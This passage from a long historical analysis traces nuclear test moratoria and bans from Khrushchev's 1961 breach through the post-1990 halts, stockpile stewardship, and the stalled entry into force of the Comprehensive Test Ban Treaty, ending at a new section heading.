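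The United States wanted foreign staff at the control posts and inspectors who could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, while the Soviet Union wanted its own people at the posts and a veto over the visits. Both sides knew that inspectors would see more than test sites. Eisenhower valued the chance to get "qualified observers" into a closed society, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". McDonnell recommends verification that is intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but not so intrusive that it becomes intelligence gathering. In 1959 it was hard to separate verification from intelligence gathering, partly because the Americans did not want to.

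In May 1959 Khrushchev gave some ground. He suggested a fixed number of inspections a year, which would avoid a vote on each one, and said the number need not be large. American officials were then discussing 100 a year, which McCone thought too few. In July George Kistiakowsky, the next science adviser, told Eisenhower that the United States could be confident of catching a series of tests below five kilotons only if it inspected all of the roughly 1,715 Soviet tremors a year that matched a half-kiloton explosion. That count relied on the faulty earthquake data. American scientists had also begun to argue that a country could muffle an explosion inside a huge cavity. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

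In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and at high altitude, along with underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or about 20 kilotons. Smaller underground tests would remain legal. The Soviets accepted in March on condition that everyone also stop these smaller tests for four or five years while scientists worked on detection. McCone and the Pentagon objected to another pause without controls. Eisenhower overruled them, though he wanted a shorter pause. The leaders were to settle the remaining issues, the length of the pause and the number of inspections, when they met in Paris in May.

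On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the Paris summit collapsed. The U-2 incident was not the only obstacle to a treaty, because the two sides were still far apart on inspections. The Soviets first proposed a number in July, offering three inspections a year. The Americans and British wanted 20, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors above the threshold.

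### Both governments prepare to leave

John F. Kennedy had promised during the 1960 campaign to honour any moratorium that Eisenhower left him. Two days after the election, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission gave a speech on the need for early underground tests. Kennedy ignored it and offered concessions. By May 1961 his negotiators were willing to accept as few as 12 inspections, and 19 control posts in the Soviet Union instead of 22.

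American officials increasingly worried about secret Soviet tests, although they had no evidence of any. An intelligence estimate in April 1961 judged that the Soviets had probably not tested, because exposure would be too politically damaging. Robert Komer of the White House staff admitted in May that the military case for resuming tests had more to do with what the Soviets might be learning in secret than with what the United States would learn.

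In early June Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna. Khrushchev again threatened Western access to West Berlin, an enclave inside East Germany, and refused to accept more than three inspections. Afterward, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the problem was "how to disengage from these negotiations" in a way that made the Soviets seem to blame. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, suggested proposing a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests, which he expected the Soviets to reject.

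A panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky told Kennedy there was no urgent technical need to test. On 27 July he nonetheless decided that the government should prepare for tests "not earlier than 1962". In early August he told the National Security Council that America should resume testing "fairly soon", but that opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem.

Khrushchev had already decided to revoke the moratorium, and in July he announced the decision at a special meeting in the Kremlin. Only the weapons designer Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, a history from the American Institute of Physics. Sakharov argued that new tests would have little technical value and would damage international security. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, according to the website sakharov.space.

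In the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an estimate agreed on 7 September, the American intelligence agencies put the Soviet decision to resume testing in late July but thought that preparations at the test sites had been under way "for many months". According to a report archived by Papers Past, the British Foreign Office complained that the Russians must have been preparing while still discussing a treaty in Geneva.

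The preparations are weaker evidence of bad faith than the Foreign Office implied. A government can prepare its test sites as a precaution, as Kennedy ordered his own government to do in July. The CIA thought the Soviets had expected the Americans to resume testing first and take the blame. By midsummer neither government still wanted the moratorium, and each hoped the other would end it.

### The tests resume

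The State Department's *Editorial Note* puts the Soviet announcement of renewed nuclear testing at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August 1961, already 31 August in Moscow. American intelligence knew it was coming, and the White House replied within about two hours. The Soviet government blamed the "threatening attitude" of the Western powers over Berlin and claimed it could build 100-megaton bombs, according to realtime1960s' *Soviets to Resume Nuclear Tests*, a retrospective news digest. The White House (1961) called the announcement "a form of atomic blackmail".

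American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion on 1 September, and analysts guessed its yield at about 150 kilotons. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each side would monitor from its own territory, with no inspectors. The Soviets had exploded their third device before Khrushchev formally refused on 9 September. "They had spit in our eye three times," Kennedy said afterwards, explaining why he had ordered American tests. He had wanted the first American shot to be bigger than the first Soviet one, but it yielded only 2.6 kilotons when it was fired underground on 15 September.

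The Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Khrushchev told Nehru on 7 September that his scientists planned to test bombs of 10 to 20 megatons. On 30 October, despite an appeal from the UN General Assembly, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons at a height of 4,000 metres. The flash was visible 1,000 kilometres away. Kennedy put off American atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962. Burr and Montford count more than 200 Soviet and American tests combined in 1961 and 1962.

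### Why Khrushchev broke the pledge

Khrushchev explained his decision to resume testing to Nehru in the Kremlin on 6 September. In the Soviet transcript, the Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he says that he had proposed a peace treaty with Germany and that the West had answered with threats of war. He says he had to either capitulate or show his strength, and calls this "a decision made under duress". Khrushchev wanted the good opinion of Nehru, who led a neutral country, which is a reason to treat his account with care.

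The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) of 31 August also linked the decision to Khrushchev's fear that he would get no concessions over Berlin, especially after the border between the city's sectors closed. But he had told his scientists to prepare for tests weeks before the border closed on 13 August, so the closure cannot have caused the decision, though it may have influenced the announcement. Berlin had also been in crisis, off and on, since 1958, and Khrushchev had kept his tests suspended for most of that time. The crisis therefore explains the timing of his decision better than it explains why he wanted to test.

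The military reasons had built up over a longer time. The CIA listed the need for warheads for missile defence, very large bombs, lighter small ones and designs that used less nuclear material, and thought missile defence the most urgent. The day before, Khrushchev had told Nehru that his first three tests were of small anti-missile and anti-aircraft weapons. He also complained that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer than a third as many tests as the United States, Britain and France. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations made a similar comparison to an American colleague that week, and said that very large bombs would save scarce material.

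Sakharov's objection is the best opposing evidence, since he knew the weapons and had nothing to gain by speaking up. Later American assessments partly support him. In December 1961, even after the Soviet series, American and British experts still thought the United States had the overall advantage, though they feared it would lose that advantage within two or three years if it did not test in the atmosphere. The Soviet military could have learned a good deal from the tests without changing the balance much.

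These motives also help answer McDonnell's question of why Moscow would propose a freeze if it preserved the American lead. State Department analysts suggested in 1958 that the Soviets saw a test ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and as an excuse for refusing it to China. France's first test reduced that benefit, while the disadvantage of not testing kept growing for the Soviets, who were behind.

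McDonnell argues that rival powers cooperate on nuclear risks when neither expects to gain on the other, when leaders think in years instead of months, and when cheating is hard to hide. All three conditions looked good in 1958 but bad by the summer of 1961. His argument, which draws mainly on what American officials believed, explains Washington's change of mind convincingly but the Soviet decision less well. Khrushchev did not tell Nehru that he suspected the Americans of secret tests. The failure to agree on inspections prevented a treaty and lost the moratorium its supporters in Washington, but the Soviet government, which resumed testing first, was not the one worried about cheating.

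Other countries influenced the timing more than the outcome. Khrushchev asked Nehru why everyone appealed to him and not to the French, who were still testing. This was a fair debating point, but he had tolerated French tests for a year and a half. China disliked the idea of a test ban, and the CIA expected China to welcome the Soviet decision to resume testing but to get no more help with its own bomb.

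Neutral governments had tried to deter either side from resuming tests first. In July 1961 India had declared that any state that resumed testing would be "primarily responsible" for what followed. In *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*, Stevenson (1961), the American ambassador, wanted Kennedy to hold Nehru to that statement. Fear of such condemnation clearly held Kennedy back, but Khrushchev seems to have judged that he could withstand it. He made his announcement just before 25 non-aligned leaders met in Belgrade. The CIA thought he probably chose this timing so that they could not condemn a resumption before he had declared one. He may also have hoped that frightened neutrals would press Washington to negotiate.

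He was mostly right, since the leaders in Belgrade sent similar letters to Moscow and Washington asking for a summit. But Nehru, who delivered the letter to Moscow, told Khrushchev that the tests were a blow to people everywhere who had believed testing was over. His protest suggests that an expectation against testing had formed in under three years. That expectation made the Soviet and American leaders hesitate, but it could not stop a leader who thought he had something to gain from testing.

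### Would a signed treaty have stopped him?

A treaty would have removed some ambiguities. The United States could not have declared itself free to test at the end of 1959, and nobody could have argued about which Western powers the Soviet pledge covered. Khrushchev would have had to break a ratified agreement or give formal notice that he was leaving it. Lipson's theory implies that this would have damaged his reputation more than ending the moratorium did, and the Chayeses would expect a stronger reaction than the one from Belgrade.

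It probably would not have been enough. Khrushchev had made his 1959 pledge publicly and plainly, and he broke it knowing the reaction would be bad. Two months later he ignored the General Assembly's appeal not to test the largest bomb. A treaty would almost certainly also have had an exit clause, and a confrontation like the one over Berlin is the kind of danger governments cite when they use one.

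A requirement of six months' notice, like the CTBT's, would have given the Americans time to prepare. Without it, they needed two weeks to conduct a small, poorly instrumented underground test and almost eight months to begin testing in the atmosphere. This delay is the best support in the record for the Joint Chiefs' 1954 warning that Moscow would prepare during a pause and then abandon it. Their other fear, that the Soviets would use the pause to catch up, had not come true when testing resumed.

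The lack of a treaty was not an independent cause of the moratorium's failure because, as the argument of Downs and colleagues would suggest, both had some of the same causes. The Senate would not have approved a comprehensive ban without serious inspections, and Khrushchev rejected them because, by his own account, they would have exposed Soviet weakness. That weakness also gave him a reason to test, so a Soviet leader secure enough to sign such a treaty in 1960 would have had less need to break it in 1961.

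### From the breach to the 1963 treaty

In November 1961, after finishing their big tests, the Soviets proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, along with an open-ended moratorium on underground tests, all without inspectors. The Americans and British rejected the proposal, which would have meant another uninspected moratorium weeks after the Soviets had abandoned the last one. The Geneva talks adjourned indefinitely early in 1962.

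The two sides kept trying for a complete ban, and their positions on inspections moved closer.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| First half of 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | Inspections still required | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10; Kennedy's envoy could settle for 5 | 2 or 3 |

By 1962 an American research programme called Vela had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than Washington had claimed. The Americans concluded that they needed fewer inspections, while the Soviets concluded that none were necessary. Khrushchev agreed to inspections in principle after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and insisted that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter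 backed him. By January 1963 the Soviet offer and the number Kennedy would privately accept differed by only two or three inspections a year. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough, because the two sides had also not agreed on how inspections would work.

The negotiators instead gave up on banning underground tests. Eisenhower had suggested an atmospheric ban in April 1959, Kennedy and Macmillan did so two days after the first Soviet test of 1961, and Washington and London offered it in August 1962 as the fallback to a complete ban. Khrushchev refused each time. By 1963, the Soviet breach of the moratorium had discredited uninspected moratoria in Washington, and four years of argument had shown that Moscow would not admit enough inspectors for a complete ban. That left a treaty limited to tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.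 The American and Soviet militaries had also just spent two years collecting results from atmospheric tests, which probably made those tests easier to give up.

The breach was only one of the causes of the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Kennedy wanted a ban partly to put pressure on China, which was close to its first bomb. In June 1963 he gave a conciliatory speech at American University that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators met in Moscow in July and agreed on a text before the end of the month. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April that only tests "in all environments" could keep America ahead. They accepted the treaty after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring of the Soviets.

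## How the nuclear powers stopped testing after 1990

The 1963 treaty pushed American, Soviet and British testing underground, where it continued for almost three more decades. During that time the superpowers twice more tried restraint without a treaty in force. The first attempt lasted until the relevant treaty came into force, and the second ended after a year and a half. Between 1990 and 1996 the five recognised nuclear powers stopped testing one after another, each by its own decision and for its own reasons.

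### The limit that nobody had ratified

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons but did not enter into force until 11 December 1990. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each government separately announced in 1976 that it would observe the cap until ratification. The treaty text, which FAS also reproduces, starts the cap on 31 March 1976, so the two governments observed it for a little under 15 years before the treaty took effect.

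The Soviet Union continued high-yield testing on Novaya Zemlya until 1975, according to NTI, an American non-profit group, and the United States carried out a series of large tests in the last month before the cap began. The three nuclear powers had also rushed to test before the 1958 deadline.

The 150-kiloton cap was lower than either country's military wanted. Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the Soviet weapons and defence ministries had hoped for a sliding scale that would allow one or two explosions above a megaton and three or four of 500 kilotons. An American official later told him that the US military had asked for 600 kilotons and that Henry Kissinger had pushed the number down. Still, neither country was giving up much, since by the early 1970s, Timerbaev writes, both had essentially finished developing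 their most powerful warheads. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) likewise found that tests below 150 kilotons could meet most needs.

Designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations about them. The public pledges of 1959 had no such arrangement.

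American officials suspected for years that the Soviets were exceeding the 150-kiloton cap, largely because of faulty yield estimates. In 1990 the Senate committee ruled out any major violation. The Reagan administration also accused the Soviets of violating SALT II and stopped observing that treaty's limits in 1986, but it kept American tests under the cap. It most likely treated the two agreements differently because the SALT II limits were obstructing new American weapons and the test cap was not. The precedent is therefore encouraging mainly for unratified agreements that demand little.

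### The moratorium that Washington would not join

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was supposed to last until the end of the year, but he kept extending it. At one point he promised to continue it until the next American test. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* recounts that the test came on 10 April 1986 and that the Soviet news agency announced the next day that the moratorium was over. After the Chernobyl accident later that month, however, Gorbachev extended it again.

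The United States kept testing. *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear Arms Tests* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that a White House spokesman said tests were necessary to keep American weapons safe, reliable and effective, and that whether the Soviets resumed was "their business". He added that the two countries should first agree on how to verify the 150-kiloton limit.

A secret memorandum of 8 December 1986, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), shows why Moscow gave up its moratorium. Its signatories told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the moratorium had been of great political value, but that the United States had tested 23 times while it lasted and further abstention "might cause harm to our security". They proposed to wait for the first American test of 1987 before resuming, and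 to test at about the old rate to keep the credit the moratorium had earned. The Arms Control Association's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) attributes the resumption to pressure from the Soviet military. But the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also signed the memorandum, which suggests that the diplomats no longer expected Washington to change its mind.

The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and quickly returned to frequent testing, conducting its 16th test since the moratorium that September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. It may also have given up less than it claimed. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* quoted a British newsletter that gave the NATO view that Moscow had finished testing warheads for two new missiles before the moratorium began. FBIS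 (1986), the American service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev was mainly addressing critics of Reagan in Western Europe and the United States.

Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from testing partly because whoever tested first would be blamed. That pressure could not restrain the United States in 1986, because it was still testing and had broken no promise. Gorbachev's moratorium embarrassed the Americans a little, but each month of it did more harm to the Soviet laboratories.

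### Moscow loses its main test site

The Soviet Union's final halt to testing began with protests by its citizens. It had carried out most of its tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In February 1989 an underground test there leaked radioactive gas, and a large protest movement formed. Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, also publicly opposed testing. The last test at the site was that October, and the military moved its programme to Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, where it met protests from northern Russia and Scandinavia.

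The Soviet Union managed only one test at Novaya Zemlya in 1990, on 24 October. A United Nations (1991) register gives the official yield as between 20 and 150 kilotons. In January 1991 Moscow announced a four-month halt. Gorbachev had again failed that week to win American support for a complete ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Halt to Underground Tests for 4 Months*. After a coup against Gorbachev collapsed in August, Nazarbayev closed Semipalatinsk for good. A nuclear device that the testers had already placed there stayed behind.

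In October 1991 Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium, hoping to negotiate a test ban with the United States, according to Lewis's *U.S.-Russia Test Site Transparency Measures* (2018). The Russian government now dates its restraint from 1990, the year of the last Soviet test, according to Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* (2026).

The weapons establishment was still interested in testing. In early 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered crews on Novaya Zemlya to prepare for two to four underground tests in case the moratorium ended. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yeltsin's Ominous Move to Resume Nuclear Testing* questioned spending money on this when Russia needed billions in foreign aid. Yeltsin extended the moratorium instead. By then Russia had lost its main test site and was nearly bankrupt, which probably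 explains its restraint in those years better than any international norm does.

### Congress stops the American tests

Unlike his first, Gorbachev's second moratorium drew a response in Washington. The Cold War was over, and in 1992 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests for a year unless the former Soviet Union tested. The Senate then took up a longer plan from Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell.

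The version of 3 August 1992, in the Congressional Record, barred all tests until July 1993. It then allowed at most 15 tests, chiefly to check warheads with newly installed safety features. One test in each reporting period could be British. All American testing would end on 30 September 1996.

Senator Bennett Johnston objected that most American warheads lacked modern safety features, such as explosives that are very hard to set off by accident. He put a list of 32 nuclear weapons accidents into the record. He also read out a briefing sheet in which the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, said that improving safety "requires nuclear testing of specific designs". Johnston said that all but one of the four or five tests planned that year were for safety.

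President George H. W. Bush signed the measure on 2 October 1992. He disliked its limits on testing, but they were part of a spending bill that also paid for a particle accelerator in Texas, and an election was a month away. The last American test, an underground explosion code-named Divider, had taken place on 23 September.

The United States conducted none of the 15 tests. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the moratorium. He acknowledged that more tests could somewhat improve safety and reliability, but said they would undermine American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons and encourage other countries to test. When China tested that October, he ordered preparations for a possible American test but did not go ahead with one.

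Before the law passed, Congress added an exception. The final text bars the United States from testing after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", at which point the prohibition is lifted. France and China had finished testing by then, so they did not trigger the clause. On a plain reading, India's tests on 11 May 1998 did, and Pakistan's and North Korea's later tests would also have done so. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the clause and notes only that several foreign states have tested since 1996. Congress revised the section in 2013, but the sentence and its date remain in the U.S. Code.

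The legal ban on American testing therefore lasted just over 19 months. Since May 1998 the moratorium has been a policy that each president could change, although a test would still need funding and would have to comply with environmental and safety law or get a waiver. Presidents of both parties kept the policy for more than 25 years after the ban lapsed, which suggests that domestic legal obligation was not the main reason for American restraint.

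### Britain, France and China

Britain had no test site of its own and since 1962 had carried out all its tests in Nevada, jointly with the United States. A British minister could therefore tell Parliament in 1990 that Britain stayed within the American-Soviet limit of 150 kilotons and would accept the same monitoring (Hansard 1990). Britain's last test took place in November 1991. The amendment would have allowed a few more, but Clinton's decision not to test closed the site to Britain as well. British restraint is weak evidence of a norm against testing, since Britain had nowhere else to test.

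President François Mitterrand voluntarily suspended France's tests in the Pacific in April 1992, although his weapons scientists wanted to run more. His successor, Jacques Chirac, announced in June 1995 that France would carry out a final series of eight tests. He said France needed them to complete work on a new submarine warhead and to collect data for simulating explosions by computer. He also promised that France would then sign a complete test ban.

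After the first explosion, on 5 September, rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport terminal. Australians and New Zealanders boycotted French wine, New Zealand went to the International Court of Justice, several governments recalled their ambassadors, and the UN General Assembly deplored the testing. France continued, but ended the series in January 1996 after six tests. Chirac said the series had achieved its aims. The protests may have helped him reach that conclusion, though he had always planned to finish by May. France then dismantled its Pacific test site, which made it much harder to resume testing.

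China kept testing longest, carrying out seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996, after Moscow, Washington and London had stopped. One came days after members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, had called for "utmost restraint" on testing until a complete ban was ready. Western analysts thought the tests were for smaller warheads that new mobile missiles could carry. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium from the following day, as negotiations on the CTBT neared their end.

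When governments see a deadline coming, they test before it arrives, as they did in 1958 and early 1976 and as France and China did after 1990. Expecting a ban did not make France and China stop at once, but it gave them a reason to complete their tests.

### Keeping warheads without exploding them

The American laboratories could no longer carry out the nuclear tests they had relied on since 1945. In 1993 Clinton directed them to find other ways to make sure the arsenal worked. Under the resulting programme, known as stockpile stewardship, they study each stage of a nuclear explosion separately.

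In a modern warhead, chemical explosives crush a hollow shell of plutonium, called a pit, until a chain reaction starts. Hydrogen gas inside the pit begins to fuse and releases more neutrons, which speed up the reaction. The energy from this first stage then compresses and ignites a second stage. Scientists can test almost everything before the chain reaction with real parts. At Los Alamos, a machine called DARHT takes X-ray pictures of a mock pit as it implodes, with another heavy metal in place of the plutonium. In tunnels under Nevada, scientists use real plutonium in subcritical experiments. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 of these experiments between the 1992 moratorium and May 2024.

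The later stages are harder to reproduce. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a tiny fuel capsule, to create temperatures and pressures otherwise found only in stars and nuclear explosions. In December 2022 a capsule released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Scientists use supercomputers to combine these results into a simulation of the whole weapon, which they check against records of the 1,054 tests the United States counts as its own. Technicians also take apart warheads from the stockpile every year to look for signs of ageing.

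Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave a fair description of the non-nuclear tests in November 2025, saying that they check whether the other parts of a weapon "deliver the appropriate geometry" and set up the nuclear explosion, according to Losey (2025) in *Experts*. No experiment now shows the stages working together in a complete warhead.

In October 1999 the directors of the three US weapons laboratories told the Senate that stockpile stewardship, the program for maintaining warheads without nuclear tests, had a good chance of success. They could not guarantee it, mainly because its most important tools were unfinished. Confidence has grown since. Each year the directors and the commander of US nuclear forces report on whether the weapons are safe and reliable. Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons complex and a former director of the Sandia laboratory, said in August 2024 that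 the United States had "no technical reasons" to test. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that renewed testing would let Russia and China catch up.

These assurances apply to designs that the United States has already tested, or to close variants of them. The more a new warhead differs from tested designs, the less scientists can check their simulations against past test data, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts worry new designs could lead to demands for testing. The laboratory directors also have an interest in a well-funded programme. For 2026 the government requested $4.2 billion for stewardship research and engineering, $1.1 billion more than the year before. However, a director who wanted to resume testing could presumably have requested money for that too.

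### India, Pakistan and North Korea

All ten nuclear tests since the CTBT opened for signature were carried out by countries outside the group of recognised nuclear powers. India tested once in 1974 and then not again for 24 years. In December 1995 American satellites spotted preparations at India's desert test site, and the government of Narasimha Rao called them off under pressure from Washington. The Hindu nationalist BJP won power in March 1998 and tested within two months. Indian officials now knew what the satellites could see, and they hid the preparations so well that American intelligence missed them.

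The CTBT seems to have encouraged India to test as well as restrained it. Indian officials saw the treaty as an attempt to preserve the advantage of countries that had already done all the testing they wanted. They also expected the pressure to sign to grow, so a later test would have brought heavier consequences.

Pakistan tested on 28 May 1998, despite calls and offers of aid from Clinton. American law required him to impose sanctions on both India and Pakistan, which stopped most aid, arms sales and government credit. Japan suspended aid too, and the UN Security Council condemned the tests. The sanctions hurt Pakistan, which was close to default, much more than India. Clinton began to relax them within months, and President George W. Bush lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

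India and Pakistan announced moratoria soon after their 1998 tests and have kept them since. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to let India buy civilian reactors and fuel, after it repeated its pledge not to test. Under American law, another Indian test would end nuclear cooperation with the United States. India has had a technical reason to test again, however. Its government says that one of the 1998 devices was a successful hydrogen bomb, but K. Santhanam, a senior scientist on the project, said in 2009 that it had yielded far less than claimed.

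North Korea tested six times between October 2006 and September 2017. Its first explosion was smaller than a kiloton, and most estimates of the last are well above 100 kilotons. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test and tightened them after later ones, eventually banning most of the country's exports, but the tests continued. In April 2018 Kim Jong Un announced that his country no longer needed nuclear tests, and the following month his government blew up tunnels at the test site in front of foreign journalists. He said at the start of 2020 that he no longer felt bound by the halt, but North Korea has not declared a test since 2017.

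Pakistan tested 17 days after India's first explosions of 1998, which gives some support to the fear that one test would lead to many others. But no other country responded to either of them with a test, and none responded to North Korea, even though its neighbours include Russia and China and its tests seriously threatened two American allies. One test looks likely to prompt another when the countries are direct rivals, particularly if one of them has a device ready. An American or Russian test would therefore be more dangerous than a North Korean one, because the United States and Russia would each probably see the other's test as a direct challenge.

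### A norm, or no more need for tests?

The leading nuclear powers stopped needing tests largely because they had decided to stop testing. This weakens the simplest alternative to a norm as an explanation, which is that they stopped because they had learned enough. They did have a great deal of data, but in 1992 the American laboratories did not say they were finished. Livermore said it needed tests to make warheads safer, and Congress allowed 15. The United States gave up those tests first, then spent billions of dollars over many years on finding substitutes.

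France in 1995 is a similar case. It had already carried out 204 tests, more than any country except the two superpowers, and its government still said that it needed eight more. No number of tests is automatically enough for a nuclear power. France had a real need for data for the simulations that would replace testing, and it broke a three-year moratorium to get it, despite protests around the world. But it needed that data because it expected testing to end soon. France resumed testing out of interest, and it stopped for good only months later because a ban was approaching.

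China's halt is harder to explain by a lack of need for more tests, because it stopped after 45 tests and had less experience and computing power than the United States. Beijing had probably finished the warheads it most wanted, and it may have thought that a ban would hold back the Americans more than itself. It also cared about its standing among developing countries, which had wanted a test ban since Nehru's time. China's halt is weaker evidence of restraint if the American accusations of secret Chinese tests are true.

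India's 1998 tests show the limits of a norm against testing. The five major powers had all stopped testing and signed a treaty, yet India tested because it wanted a proven arsenal and had never accepted the norm. Other countries quickly condemned the tests, but the penalties were bearable and soon faded. India has had reasons to test again since then but has not done so, probably more because its access to foreign reactors, fuel and technology depends partly on its moratorium than because it feels that testing is wrong.

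The norm against testing has therefore done less than its supporters suggest to stop governments that badly wanted to test, but more to shape what they did afterwards. It gave France and China a deadline for finishing their tests, and it gave Clinton a reason to refuse tests that could have helped the US weapons laboratories. It also allowed other governments to reward India for not testing again. None of these governments has since faced a problem with its arsenal that its leaders thought only a test could solve.

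## Why the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is not in force, and what it does all the same

France and China hurried to finish their nuclear tests in 1996 because they expected a ban, but thirty years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is still not in force. By the summer of 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, but nine others must ratify it before it can take effect. The signatories have meanwhile built most of what the treaty was supposed to create, including a worldwide monitoring network and an organisation in Vienna with more than 300 staff.

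### What the treaty forbids, and when it would start

In Article I, each party promises not to test nuclear weapons or set off any other nuclear explosion, and to stop anyone else from doing so on territory it controls. It also promises not to encourage or take part in nuclear explosions carried out by others. According to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the ban covers every environment and has no minimum yield. The treaty does not allow reservations to its articles, so a government cannot join while reserving the right to test below some limit.

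The treaty's terms bind no state until it enters into force under Article XIV. The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces, requires all 44 states listed in Annex 2 to ratify, and the ban starts 180 days after the last of them does. This rule gives each of the 44 a veto, Peru and Bangladesh as much as the United States, and a government can use it simply by not ratifying.

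The negotiators foresaw delays but provided only a weak remedy. If the treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified it could hold a conference and decide by consensus how to speed up ratification, using measures "consistent with international law". They cannot shorten the list of states that must ratify, because the treaty can be amended only once it is in force. States have held 14 of these conferences, and in September 2025 the participants declared that the prospect of entry into force "remains unclear".

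Ratification among the 44 states was fast at first and then stopped. The dates in the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show that 26 of the 35 states whose ratifications still stand had ratified by mid-October 1999. Indonesia was the most recent to ratify, in February 2012, although the Council on Foreign Relations still lists it among the holdouts.

The total of 179 ratifications does not include Russia. *Hiroshima Report 2024* (Hiroshima for Global Peace, 2024) counted 177 at the end of 2023, after Russia had withdrawn its ratification. Papua New Guinea then became the 178th state, and Tonga became the 179th when it signed and ratified on 7 July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). Some accounts still include Russia when they count the Annex 2 states that have ratified, such as Kommersant, which put that number at 36 in September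 2026.

### Why 44 states have a veto

The Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that works by consensus, negotiated the treaty between 1994 and 1996. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing for good unless India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes and had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), did too. The United States would have accepted an easier rule for bringing the treaty into force, but it could not get a treaty without the other powers.

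Singling out three countries would have been awkward, so the drafters used criteria that also covered many others. Annex 2 lists the states that were members of the Conference on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session and, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, had a power or research reactor. The Conference had admitted 23 new members only the day before, including Israel and North Korea, so an earlier cut-off would have left both off the list.

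The Chemical Weapons Convention had a much easier rule for entry into force. It needed ratification by any 65 states, and it took effect in April 1997, before Russia had joined. The same rule would have brought the CTBT into force in the early 2000s. But the treaty would have bound Britain, France and Russia while leaving the United States, China and India free to test, which the negotiators wanted to avoid. Russia would probably not have stayed in such a treaty for long.

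India had called for an end to testing since Nehru's time, but it turned against this treaty, partly because the nuclear powers refused to commit to disarming by a fixed date. It also complained that the ban let rich countries keep improving their weapons with computers and subcritical experiments. When the drafters made Indian ratification a condition of entry into force, India protested that they were trying to coerce a sovereign state. Indian officials thought the conferences of ratifying states could be used to organise pressure, or even sanctions, against India.

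India's complaint about coercion had some merit. A country that dislikes a treaty can usually stay out without stopping anyone else, but under Article XIV the test ban could not take effect for any country unless India ratified it. The rule also gave India the power to block a treaty it considered unfair.

IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the negotiations ended without consensus on 9 August 1996 and that India then blocked the Conference from adopting the text. Australia instead took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against. Arundhati Ghose, the Indian ambassador, said that India would not sign, "not now, nor later".

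The other governments adopted the entry rule knowing that India, one of the 44 states that had to ratify the treaty, had promised not to. They may have hoped that India would give in, as France and China had when they agreed to stop testing. A less generous explanation is that some of the nuclear powers didn't mind a treaty that might never bind them.

### The nine governments and their reasons

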